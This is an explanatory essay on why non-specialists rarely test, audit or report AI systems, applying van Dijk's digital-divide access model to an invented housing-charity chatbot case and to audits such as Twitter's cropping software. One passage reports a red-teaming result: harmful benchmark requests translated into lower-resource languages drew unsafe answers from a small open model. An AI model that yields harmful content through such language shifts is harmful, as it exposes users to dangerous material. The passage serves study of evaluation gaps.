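# Barriers to non-specialist participation in AI safety evaluation, auditing and incident reporting

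## What taking part means, and four kinds of barrier

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, governments and independent researchers test AI systems, audit them and collect reports of the harm they do. Much of this work concerns general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Specialists do most of the testing and auditing. Nurses, tenants, teachers and small charities use these systems or are affected by their mistakes. In principle they too can test a model, join an audit or report what went wrong, but few of them do.

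The barriers can be hard to see from outside, because even specialists run into them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a single form on which anyone can report a fault in an AI system, found that many researchers who look for such faults did not know about the existing reporting channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A tenant or a charity is at a greater disadvantage, often not knowing that such channels exist or what the activities behind them involve.

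### Five activities, one charity

In an invented case, several tenants facing eviction come to a housing charity for advice, believing that a landlord may change the locks once the rent is two months late. They got this idea from a chatbot, but it is wrong, because in their country the landlord needs a court order. A property website offers the chatbot, which it built on another company's model, so the website is a downstream provider. The charity is a third party because it neither developed the system nor works under contract to the developer.

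An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system does or can do, with a stated way of scoring the results. Before anyone opened the chatbot, the charity would write down sixty questions that tenants really ask, have its housing lawyer answer each one, and set a marking rule that separates harmless errors from those that could lead to someone losing their home. Volunteers would then put every question to the chatbot several times, because its answers can vary, and two caseworkers would mark the answers without seeing each other's marks. The result would be a rate, such as nine dangerous answers in a hundred, which the charity could compare with another chatbot's rate or with the same chatbot's rate three months later.

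An audit examines an AI system against stated criteria to hold someone accountable for the result. Here the charity needs a standard that binds somebody, such as the website's own promise of accurate advice or a rule of consumer law. It would compare the error rate it measured with that standard, ask the website's operator how it handles complaints, and publish a verdict that names the website. The evaluation can supply evidence for the audit, but an error rate is only a measurement unless there is a criterion to judge it by and someone answerable for it. If tenants help to choose the harms, the tests or the verdict, the audit is participatory. They might insist, for example, that a correct answer counts as a failure if nobody reading it in a second language can follow it, when the lawyer had considered only wrong answers.

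In red teaming, people try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A caseworker who has heard many muddled stories about tenancies is well placed to do this. In her prompts, she leaves out the date of the notice, confuses the landlord with the letting agent, or insists that a friend got different advice. She collects the failures and the wordings that produced them. Nobody can estimate from these how often ordinary tenants meet such failures, because she went looking for them.

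The last two activities are flaw reporting and incident reporting. A flaw report describes a way in which a system can behave harmfully, whether or not anyone has come to harm. The charity would send the developer the question about locks, the wrong answer, the date and the version of the chatbot. An incident report describes an event, such as a client reading the answer on a certain day, believing it, moving out and losing her tenancy. Longpre and colleagues make a similar distinction. "Flaw" is their broadest term, covering any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They define an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A wider definition of an incident, which is more helpful for a charity, also counts near misses, such as a client who had packed her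 bags but rang the charity first.

The words "hazard" and "vulnerability" confuse newcomers. Safety engineers use the first and security professionals the second, and Longpre and colleagues define both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. In security work, "vulnerability" also suggests an attacker. Nobody attacked the tenants, so a caseworker who sees a form headed "vulnerability report" could reasonably conclude that it is meant for someone else.

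### Who counts as a non-specialist

A non-specialist is a person or organisation without professional training in AI evaluation or auditing. Non-specialists may be trained in other fields, so who counts as one depends on the task. The charity's lawyer has never designed a test of a language model, but she is the only person in this example who can judge whether an answer about eviction is right. An evaluation engineer at an AI company could run ten thousand questions overnight but couldn't mark the answers, so the engineer is the non-specialist for that task.

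Specialists also differ in this way, and someone who understands how a model works may not know how to report its faults. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew less than software security experts about the bodies that coordinate responses to security weaknesses, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

Organisations need separate treatment from individuals because they see more cases but act more slowly. A tenant sees only one conversation, while the charity hears of the same wrong answer from eleven clients in a month. The charity can also keep records, hold an account in its own name and assign someone to follow up. But its trustees must approve the time, its duty of confidentiality limits what it can pass on from a client's file, and the caseworker who noticed the fault may have no authority to report it. A small firm may depend on the supplier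 it would be complaining about, and a school has to consider its pupils' data before it sends anyone a transcript. A local authority that buys a chatbot can write a right to test it into the contract, which no individual user can do.

### Van Dijk's four kinds of access

The scheme for sorting these obstacles comes from research on the digital divide, the gap between people who have access to computers and the internet and people who do not. Jan van Dijk, a communication scholar at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, objected in the late 1990s that the word "access" covered several different things. Van Dijk and Hacker (2003), in *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon*, set out his four kinds together with the barrier to each:

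- Mental access: people lack elementary digital experience, because they have no interest, feel anxious about computers or find the technology unattractive.
- Material access: people own no computer or have no network connection.
- Skills access: people lack digital skills, because the technology is hard to use or because education and social support fall short.
- Usage access: people lack significant opportunities to use the technology.

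They complained that the public and policymakers looked almost only at hardware and thought the problem solved once everyone had a computer and a connection. In Dutch official statistics for 1998, 36 per cent of adults who already used computers scored at the bottom of a scale of digital skills, as did 67 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Household income best explained who owned the equipment, but its influence on skills and use was smaller or absent. Age and gender explained skills better than education did, so cheaper computers would have left much of the skills gap in place.

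Some people also did not want to go online. Van Dijk and Hacker cite an American survey from 2000 of households that had a computer or a television with web access but never used it to go online. Of these, 31 per cent said the reason was that they did not want to, while 17 per cent said it was too expensive.

In *Digital divide research, achievements and shortcomings*, Van Dijk (2006) renamed mental access "motivational" access and called people who decline the technology "want-nots". He also widened material access to include subscriptions and accounts. His list of the main reasons people gave for refusing the internet includes lack of money and lack of skills, as well as dislike and lack of need. People who say they do not want something may therefore have decided that they could not afford it or manage it. If researchers record only the refusal, they will misclassify a material or skills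 barrier as a motivational one.

Van Deursen and van Dijk (2015) tested the model directly in the Netherlands, where it began. In *Toward a Multifaceted Model of Internet Access for Understanding Digital Divides*, they surveyed a representative sample of the Dutch population about all four kinds of access. They found that each kind has its own causes and that the four interact. Policy had by then moved on to skills and usage, but in their results motivation and material access were still necessary throughout the process. They advised governments to work on material, skills and usage access at the same time. This advice leaves out motivation, which is a little odd given the finding.

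### Steps or a loop

If the four kinds of barrier come in a fixed order, it makes sense to address them in that order, and to pay for training only once people have the will and the equipment. Van Dijk's *A Framework for Digital Divide Research* partly supports this reading, calling the stages successive and cumulative, with each a condition of the next. But it also calls them recursive, meaning that the process begins again with every new technology, and not necessarily at the first stage. The *Digital Inclusion* page from his university's centre for the subject, at Twente, keeps to the stricter wording and describes the four phases as "sequential and conditional".

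Lamberti, Lopez-Sintas and Pandolfo (2022), in *Tackling cyclicity in causal models with cross-sectional data*, asked whether the influence also runs in the opposite direction. Using a 2016 survey of 151,660 European internet users, they estimated path coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity in a statistical model depends on another. In the forward direction, physical access predicted skills (0.46) and, more weakly, usage (0.24), while skills predicted usage strongly (0.65). When they reversed the direction, usage predicted physical access at 0.54 and skills at 0.76, both higher than the corresponding forward figures.

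Lamberti and colleagues explain that these backward figures deserve less trust than the forward ones. They surveyed each person only once, so they had no later measurement of access and skills to predict. Instead, they took the usage score that their first model had computed from access and skills, and used it to predict those same two things. Some of the agreement is therefore built in, and they expect the true effect to be smaller. They also left motivation out of the test because they had no measure of attitudes. It is plausible that usage improves skills, since people learn by doing, but the strength of the effect is still unknown.

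A Dutch survey from November 2014 is sometimes relevant to the same dispute, though its terms can mislead. *The Compoundness and Sequentiality of Digital Inequality* (Van Deursen, Helsper and colleagues, 2017) covers 1,101 internet users and reports both "sequential" and "compound" exclusion. Exclusion is sequential when poor skills go with less varied use, and less varied use with fewer practical benefits. For example, people who used the internet for education were much more likely to have gained a certificate through it (a correlation of 0.71). Exclusion is compound when people who lack one skill tend to lack others, or people who miss one kind of use tend to miss others. "Compound" does not mean here that the four kinds of access reinforce one another. Everyone in the sample was already online, so the survey could not show what happens at the motivational and material stages.

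Neither survey followed the same people over time, so neither can show which shortage came first. It is safer to treat the four as conditions that must all hold, and that can strengthen or weaken one another, than as steps in a fixed order. For example, the housing charity's staff learn how to write a second report by writing the first, but they may never write the second if nobody answers the first.

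### From using AI to examining it

Several researchers have already applied digital-divide ideas to AI. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) lists van Dijk's four kinds in its literature review. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italy, recasts the first divide as one of willingness, since attitudes may matter more than owning a device in a country with good connections. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) examines differences in what people do with AI, beyond who has access to it. All three concern people who use AI for their own purposes. Applying the four kinds to people who test AI or report on it is an analytical choice, which surveys of internet users cannot show to be right. In that setting, the four kinds become the following.

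| Kind of barrier | When the task is to test, audit or report on AI | In the housing charity |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational | A person could take part but sees no reason to, or fears the consequences | The trustees expect the website to ignore them, or to sue |
| Material | A person wants to take part but lacks model access, money, time, equipment or legal permission | The charity cannot pay for the version of the chatbot its clients use |
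| Skills | A person has the will and the means but does not know how to design, run or interpret the test, or write the report | Staff have forty bad answers and no idea whether that is a high error rate |
| Usage | A willing, equipped and able person has no suitable occasion, tool or channel, or uses one without effect | The website's contact form accepts only billing and login problems |

The fit is imperfect in at least three ways. People mostly go online for their own benefit, whereas the charity's flaw report mainly protects tenants it will never meet, so motivation matters more here. Internet providers want customers to connect, while an AI developer decides who may test its model and has reasons to prefer that some people do not. The usage row also includes a report that has no effect, which digital-divide researchers would treat separately, as a "third-level" divide in the benefits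 people get.

Van Dijk's model is also harder to apply to organisations. Its categories describe one person, but in a charity the will, the budget, the skill and the authority to send a report may belong to four people. His later *Digital Divide* (2017) allows for this by describing an approach that studies people's positions and relationships as well as their individual traits. It also notes that support from colleagues, family or school affects every phase of access. He had earlier mentioned managers who refused to use the internet and had their secretaries do it for them, so the office had access even though the managers themselves did not.

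### Telling the kinds apart

One way to classify a barrier is to ask which of the four conditions would let the person act if it alone changed. If more money would be enough, with no change in the person's will, skill or available channels, the barrier is material.

Sometimes no single change is enough. A charity with no subscription and no one who can design a sample needs both the subscription and training to produce an evaluation. A donor who gave some such charities only the subscription and others only the training might conclude that neither money nor skill matters. In other cases, either of two changes would be enough. A mildly annoyed tenant who abandons a long form might finish it if it were shorter, or if she were more determined. The test then gives two answers, and the choice between them depends on which change is easier and who can make it.

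A developer may suspend a researcher's account because she probes its chatbot for dangerous answers. If she still wants to continue, knows how, and would resume once she got the account back, the barrier is material. This agrees with van Dijk's decision to count accounts under material access. The same suspension can create a motivational barrier for a colleague who still has his account but stops testing because he has seen what happened to her. A safe harbour, which is a promise by a developer or a legal rule that good-faith research will not be punished, could in principle lower both barriers.

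The same compulsory field on a form can be a usage barrier for one person and a skills barrier for another. Security professionals give many publicly known software weaknesses a catalogue number, the best known being the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and some of the people Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted AI reports to be compatible with that system. Suppose a reporting form required such a number. The caseworker does not know what it is, and explaining it would not help her, because her complaint about tenancy advice does not qualify for one. She could send the report if the field were optional, so by the test this is a usage barrier. A security researcher whose finding does qualify, but who does not know how to request a number, faces a skills barrier, because a short lesson would be enough. Van Dijk's original list would have pointed towards skills in both cases,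 since it counts technology that is hard to use among the causes of poor skills. For AI reporting it is worth departing from him here, because otherwise a badly designed form can be mistaken for ignorance on the part of the person filling it in.

The model works least well for a patient whose hospital appointment comes three months late because an AI system ranked her referral as not urgent, and who has not been told that a machine did the ranking. She may well complain about the delay, but the hospital will record her letter as a complaint about waiting times. She is already angry enough to complain, has a phone and the time, and writes well, and a channel exists that would accept an AI incident report. Improving any of these would not lead her to file one, because she does not know that an AI was involved. Van Dijk's non-users knew that computers existed and that they did not have one,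 and his model assumes at least that much awareness. Her case can be classed under usage, since as far as she can tell she has had no occasion to file an AI report. But she has to recognise that an AI was involved before she can have a motive to report it, so the barrier belongs at the start of the process as much as at the end. Only the hospital, or somebody else who knows, can remove it.

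## The argument for non-specialist participation and its limits

Removing barriers costs money and effort, so the case for doing it depends on what non-specialists would add. The usual argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an AI system's behaviour harms anyone depends partly on who uses it, where and for what.
2. Developers and professional evaluators know only some of these settings.
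3. The people who use a system or live with its decisions know others.
4. What they notice can become evidence that a developer, a regulator or a court can act on.
5. An evaluation that leaves them out will therefore miss some harms.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, which is that no cheaper method would find the same harms.

### Harms that depend on context

The first premise is true of the housing charity's chatbot, whose answer about locks is wrong in one country but might be right in another. It was also true of a photo-captioning system described in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021). The system's developers had spent months looking for gender and racial bias, but they learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

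Context matters much less for some other harms. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any language and any country. The argument is therefore stronger for advice, translation, ranking and descriptions of people than for the most destructive kinds of misuse.

The captioning system also supports the second premise, as does Twitter's photo-cropping software. The company said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but users still found bias. These cases show that developers miss things, but not how often, because they are failures that became public and there is no matching count of the harms that developers found and fixed before release.

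### Everyday algorithm auditing

Shen and colleagues call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when people notice a harmful behaviour while using a system and then look into it. They gathered 15 cases, starting with ones they already knew and then searching news and social media for more, and examined four closely.

Two of the four concerned Twitter's cropping software, which chose which part of a picture to show in a preview. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a doctoral student, posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the preview showed only Madland. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users began testing explanations. One put Barack Obama at one end of a long image and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the software was responding to McConnell's red tie, so a user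 swapped the ties, and McConnell still appeared. Thousands of people joined in, Twitter apologised, and in May 2021 it dropped the cropping algorithm.

In January 2019 another user had pointed out that the same software cropped out the heads of two women in a picture but kept those of two men. Few people pursued the issue, and little came of it. Shen and colleagues could not say why the two cases had such different outcomes.

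The cases support the third premise, but several of the people who started these audits were specialists, so "everyday" describes the use rather than the user. Two of them noticed a problem through personal experience and used their training to prove it. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement linking it with an arrest record. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher on algorithmic bias, found that face-analysis software could not detect her face unless she wore a white mask.

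### From complaint to evidence

How much proof a complaint needs depends on what it claims. Shen and colleagues separate instance-based audits, in which one example is enough, from comparison-based audits, which have to show a pattern. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", that case was enough, regardless of how often it happened. Sweeney, by contrast, had to search for many names associated with Black people and compare the advertisements with those for other names.

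Two review sites illustrate this difference. Booking.com guests found that giving a hotel the lowest mark on every question still produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could repeat the test, a researcher confirmed the result in a formal audit, and the company later lowered the minimum to 1. On Yelp, small business owners believed that the site hid their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising, but their separate experiences could not establish a pattern. Almost 700 lawsuits followed and none succeeded, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a lack of scientific evidence.

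Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied how users divide the work of an audit. They collected tweets about four audits and kept 17,984 after removing irrelevant ones. They labelled 1,800 by hand according to each tweet's role in the audit, and trained a classifier, which was 88 per cent accurate, to label the rest. One audit was the Twitter cropping case, and the others concerned ImageNet Roulette, Portrait AI and the Apple Card. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that attached labels, many of them offensive, to people's photographs. Portrait AI was an app that redrew people as European paintings and, according to users, made people of colour look white. The Apple Card was a credit card that some customers said gave women lower limits.

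| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 6% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Supplied evidence | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
| Passed on news or drew others in | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Put the case in a wider context | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| Reacted, usually with emotion | 69% | 13% | 8% | under 1% |

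Most people posted only once, and between 6 and 14 per cent, depending on the case, posted more. A small group posted far more often. According to their profiles, seven of the ten most prolific posters in the Twitter cropping case had a research, scientific or technical background, as did six of the ten for ImageNet Roulette and one of the ten for Portrait AI. The "evidence" row needs some caution, because many Portrait AI users were only sharing their portraits and weren't trying to audit anything.

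In the Apple Card case, the evidence was mostly customers' testimony about their own credit limits. New York's financial regulator opened an investigation on the strength of that testimony, but found no illegal discrimination and blamed poor management of the card's launch. Critics disputed its method. In the Twitter case, specialists later measured how the software treated different racial and gender groups. The fourth premise therefore holds best when users find the problem and someone else measures it.

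All these systems were narrower than a frontier model and easier for users to test together. Anyone could post the Obama picture and see how the software cropped it. A chatbot answers in private, may answer the same question differently an hour later, and changes whenever the developer updates it. Users of frontier models can still find individual failures, but they will have more trouble confirming failures that others report.

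### What developers and researchers publish

A more systematic check on the second premise is to look at what developers publish when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) scored 186 release reports and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The scores covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the results. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

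Part of that gap comes from how the team chose its sources. It searched for third-party papers by subject, so a paper that did not cover a subject would rarely have entered the sample, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for everything it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, and a detailed evaluation can still be bad.

The team also interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required, and that the current political climate had led the company to play down bias. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. The second premise does not cover developers like these, who knew about the problem and kept quiet. More observers would not help much in such cases, but a duty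 to disclose might.

The study is weaker evidence for the third premise, because its third parties were mostly researchers writing peer-reviewed papers or running public leaderboards, and it considered models apart from any particular use. But non-specialists could plainly add something on one of its subjects, data and moderation labour, since content moderators already know what they earn and what they have to look at. Only 8 per cent of the release reports covered this subject, and third parties hardly covered it either. A non-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that "nontechnical stakeholders" needed ways to "translate their experiences".

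### Searching a list and adding to it

A professional evaluator can also search thoroughly within an incomplete threat model, meaning here the set of harms, attacks and settings that a test covers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) builds an argument on this possibility. It distinguishes search efficiency, which is how well a tester finds failures within that set, from threat-model expansion, which is how quickly testers add kinds of harm that the set lacked.

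Gaikwad accepts that automated red teaming is better at the first task. On standard benchmarks it finds more failures than people do, faster and at lower cost. But most benchmark authors write in English and have American and British institutions in mind, and a more powerful search of their list will not find kinds of failure they left out. An automated attacker could try ten thousand ways of making the charity's chatbot insult a tenant without ever checking its advice on eviction.

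Gaikwad argues that developers cannot fill all such gaps after release by adding each new kind of harm once somebody reports it, because they learn only of incidents that reach them, and incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Harms to people who cannot use the reporting channels stay off the list however quickly the developer updates it.

To show that gaps remain, Gaikwad used software to translate 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad then put the English and translated requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests but gave 35 to the 375 translated ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0013). The p-value is probably too low, because the 375 translations came from the same 75 requests. Another model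 marked the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The tested model is also far from the frontier.

The experiment found familiar harms in languages other than English, but no new kind of harm. One person ran it on a laptop in about two hours, without help from speakers of those languages. It is good evidence that English-only testing leaves a gap, but a rather weak argument for involving other people, because software did nearly everything once somebody had thought of adding the languages.

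### The comparison with drug trials

Gaikwad supports the argument with two precedents. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that criminals had exploited bad implementation and careless procedures, while cryptographers had been checking the mathematics. The people who later identified new kinds of attack knew about hardware and engineering. They were outsiders to mathematical cryptography but specialists in other fields, so this precedent supports mixed expertise better than it supports lay participation.

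The second precedent is the exclusion of women from drug trials. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended keeping women who could become pregnant out of most early trials. FDA's *Evaluation of Gender Differences in Clinical Investigations* explains that a 1993 guideline lifted this restriction and told companies to collect and analyse data by sex. Gaikwad wants a similar standing expectation for AI benchmarks, under which authors would have to state which languages, jurisdictions and settings their benchmarks cover, and funders would regularly pay for evaluation outside the West.

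The history only partly fits this proposal. Gaikwad describes sixteen years of data from a "mostly male population". But in 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported that trials of most of the drugs it surveyed included enough women to detect differences between the sexes. For about a third of the drugs, trials included fewer women than the FDA's suggested minimum of 250. Often trials included women but nobody had analysed their results separately. David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner, made much the same complaint.

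The guideline did not solve the problem either, partly because it was not legally binding. GAO's *Women's Health* (2001) examined 36 drug applications submitted between 1998 and 2000. Women made up 52 per cent of participants overall but only 22 per cent in the small initial trials, which set the doses for later ones. About a third of the summary documents did not present results by sex, although a 1998 regulation required it. According to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations, the FDA did not report having a standard demographic template for its reviewers until August 2011.

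A larger difficulty is that the women in these trials took the drug and researchers measured its effects, but the women did not choose which side effects counted or decide whether the drug was safe. The AI equivalent of the 1993 guideline is to run a test in Yoruba and report those results separately. This is worth doing, but the same people still do the evaluating. A closer medical comparison for participatory auditing would be a trial in which patients helped choose which outcomes to measure.

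### Objections and replies

Some tests are unsuitable for the public. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator may need a version with its safeguards switched off, which would be dangerous to hand out. Someone then has to judge whether the answers would work in a laboratory, and a lay reader cannot tell a sound method from a plausible wrong one. Publishing the failures might also help an attacker. The objection holds for tests like these, but not for the eviction advice, because the version that misled the tenants is available to everybody. Even the weapons test may depend on the judgement of a virologist with no training in AI evaluation, who is a non-specialist by the definition used here.

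Automated testing is a more general threat to the argument, and the threat may go further than Gaikwad allows. A developer can ask a language model to imagine users in fifty countries and suggest harms for each. Gaikwad holds that automated methods do not detect missing entries in a list, and says this would be refuted if an automated attacker, given only an English-centred list, found local harms as often as local evaluators did. The Note does not run that comparison, so the claim is still open. A safer reply is that some evidence comes only from events. A model can guess that a tenant might move out after a wrong answer, but only the tenant and the people around her know whether she did.

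Lay reports are also noisy. When Li and colleagues searched for tweets about their four audits, they had to discard 46 per cent as irrelevant. In the Twitter cropping case, only about one relevant tweet in ten supplied evidence. If a developer accepted reports from everyone, its safety staff could spend their time reading complaints while serious reports waited. However, these people were posting on social media, where nobody had asked them for a date, a prompt or a screenshot. A reporting form could include fields for all three, though someone would still have to pay for the sorting. Repeated reports also have some value. Li and colleagues think the mass of single tweets helped attract the journalists whose attention led to changes.

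The last objection is that a company can consult people without giving them any power over its decisions. It can invite tenants to a workshop, thank them in its report and release the product it had already decided to release. Critics call this participation washing, by analogy with greenwashing. It can be worse than no participation, because the tenants give up their time for nothing and the company can answer later complaints by pointing out that it consulted them. A company can also acknowledge a problem without fixing it. Portrait AI's description came to include an apology to people of colour and a promise to fix the problem soon, but the developer had not fixed it when Li and colleagues wrote.

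Participants' influence can be checked against three conditions: they chose some of the harms to test, the developer had to reply to their findings, and they could publish a verdict that the developer disliked. Better intentions or more participants do not make up for a lack of influence. The Twitter users met the first and third conditions without anyone's permission. An organiser who cannot meet any of the three would do better to call the exercise user research.

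### Which tasks suit non-specialists

How much non-specialists can contribute to scrutinizing frontier models depends mainly on whether one example is enough, whether the public version of the model is sufficient, and who holds the necessary information.

| Task | Can non-specialists do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report a harmful answer or an incident | Alone | One documented example can be enough, and they saw it happen |
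| Red-team a public chatbot in their own language or trade | Alone | The public version is the right one to test, and they know what people really ask |
| Name a harm that a benchmark lacks | Alone | This takes knowledge of the setting more than of the model |
| Check translated prompts and machine-marked answers | With support | A fluent speaker can judge them, but someone has to supply the sample and the marking rule |
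| Estimate an error rate or compare groups | With support | The result depends on sampling and statistics |
| Reach an audit verdict | With support | They can choose harms and criteria, but need sound measurements to apply them to |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Not at all, except as experts in the subject | The work needs secure access, and mistakes or leaks could be serious |
| Total a developer's energy use or moderation workforce | Not at all | The developer holds the records, so outside specialists cannot do it either |

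"Alone" means without a specialist's help. The person still has to know that an AI system was involved, and needs a reason to act, a working account and somewhere to send the result.

Support from a tool, a trained colleague or a public red-teaming event risks taking the choice of question away from the people it is meant to help. Shen and colleagues contrast everyday audits with crowdsourced ones, in which researchers choose the question and pay people to carry out small tasks. A statistician helping the housing charity could easily drift into the same arrangement by replacing the tenants' question with one that is easier to measure. The tenants wanted to know whether somebody reading in a second language could follow the answer, but the statistician might count legal errors instead because that is quicker.

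## Motivational barriers and what makes people come forward

People and organisations that have a documented example of a harmful answer and someone to send it to may still do nothing, for at least five reasons.

| Reason | An individual | An organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing that one may take part | A tenant assumes that only engineers can report a chatbot | Trustees have never heard of anyone who collects AI incidents |
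| Thinking it is someone else's job | A tenant leaves it to the property website | The caseworker leaves it to her manager, who leaves it to the IT supplier |
| Expecting nothing to change | A tenant has complained to large companies before | The charity wrote to the website last year and got a standard reply |
| Fearing retaliation or exposure | A tenant does not want her landlord to learn about her debts | A firm would be creating evidence against itself |
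| Getting no pay or credit | A report takes an unpaid evening | A report takes hours that staff could spend advising clients |

All five factors apply to both individuals and organisations, though not equally. Leaving the job to someone else is mainly a problem for organisations, because they divide up their work and dealing with a fault in a chatbot may not be anyone's job. Ignorance probably stops individuals more often, since an organisation needs only one member of staff who knows. Public credit matters to a researcher building a career but hardly at all to a tenant.

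Two of the reasons are close to other kinds of barrier. The charity's barrier is motivational if it could spare the staff hours but sees better uses for them, and material if it doesn't have the hours. The tenant's barrier is motivational if she doesn't look for a channel because she doesn't know that anyone wants her report. If she looks for one and finds none, she has met a usage barrier.

### Who submits to the AI Incident Database

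The best-documented sign that few people come forward is the list of contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case through a web form, and editors review it before publication. The material is mostly news articles, so submitting usually means sending a link to a published story.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, analysed the 657 incidents in the database on 5 May 2024. Daniel Atherton had submitted 149 of them, Khoa Lam 93, Ingrid Dickinson 49 and Roman Yampolskiy 29. These four submitted 320 incidents, just under half the total. Another 96 came from submitters who gave no name.

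By 10 March 2025 the AI Incident Database had grown to 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had sent only one, and that the top submitters were current or former editors of the database. According to the database, Atherton is its lead editor, and he, Lam and Kate Perkins co-wrote a 2023 post on its blog about editing it. In the 2024 figures the three account for 263 incidents, or 40 per cent of the total. Much of the concentration therefore reflects who was running the project.

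Agarwal and Nene conclude from the narrow base of submitters that the public, industry and policymakers are largely unaware of such databases. That may be true, but they did not ask anyone, and each of the four kinds of barrier could produce the same list of submitters. The housing charity would be missing from the list if its staff saw no point in submitting, had no time, could not tell whether a wrong answer about locks counted as an incident, or had no article to send because no journalist had written about the case. The list could look much the same even without any barrier, because nobody else needs to submit a story once an editor has.

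The database had passed 5,000 reports by January 2026 and reached over 400,000 active users in 2025, according to the database's founder, Sean McGregor, in *Funding the AIID* (2026). Not knowing about the database cannot explain why those users submitted nothing, but many of them probably came to do research and had no incident to report. Finding out what holds people back would require asking those who saw a harmful answer and did not report it, or removing one barrier at a time and counting the new submitters. Participants in a Glasgow study of auditing tools did show willingness, though people who join a study may be more willing than most.

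### Whether pessimism is justified

A tenant who expects no reply from a large company could be right. In 2023 the AIID's editors began labelling official responses, meaning public statements from the organisation that built or used the system. They hoped developers would send in their own accounts of what went wrong. Only 5.8 per cent of new incidents since then have a response of any kind. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports labelled "response" and found only five that met the database's definition. None of the five seemed to have come directly from a developer or an organisation using its system.

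There is some tentative evidence that a company's response depends on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post when it harmed users but opened an internal inquiry when it harmed an organisation. Large technology companies also engaged more seriously when a regulator with authority over the harm put pressure on them. If this pattern is general, a charity writing in its own name is more likely to get a serious response than the eleven clients it speaks for, and a regulator is more likely to get one than the charity.

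These figures come from cases that reached the news, so they may miss faults that companies fixed without announcing it. But an unannounced fix doesn't motivate the next reporter, because she never hears about it.

### Why firms avoid looking

Firms also have reasons to avoid hazard analysis, in which a team works out how a product could fail and what harm would follow. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people about it, of whom four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught AI software engineering. The interviewees said that teams in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance, did formal hazard analysis because they had to comply with standards. Firms in other industries had little incentive to do it, thought it slow and often left it out. Some organisations avoided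 looking for hazards because they might then be culpable for any they found.

Recruitment showed a hint of the same fear. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people, many through personal connections, and two of those who agreed wanted to see the questions first so they could get approval to answer. The 29 who did not agree may just have been busy.

An organisation can give willing people the impression that safety work is not their job. One interviewee's team expected everyone to think about safety, yet it usually left a designer out of conversations about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer complained that colleagues withheld details from a safety team they considered not technical enough. Both cases involve people inside technology companies, and a nurse or a caseworker has even less reason to think that anyone wants her opinion.

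The interviews predate the spread of chatbots, and eight people cannot represent an industry, but the fear of culpability has not gone away. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) asked why companies had not joined the shared system of incident data that he had hoped for when he started the AIID eight years earlier. He answers that an incident record documents harm, which a plaintiff has to establish to win damages. In a lawsuit, a company may have to hand over a candid internal account of what went wrong, so the companies that understand a failure best have the strongest reason not to write it down.

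McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from it. The concern about liability also applies mostly to companies that build AI systems. A charity that only read a chatbot's answers has much less reason to fear a lawsuit over harm, unless a caseworker passed one of those answers on to a client.

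### How aviation persuades people to report

McGregor contrasts AI with aviation, where people report failures because the system exists to prevent repeats, not to punish. Like many other designers of incident reporting, he takes the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as his model.

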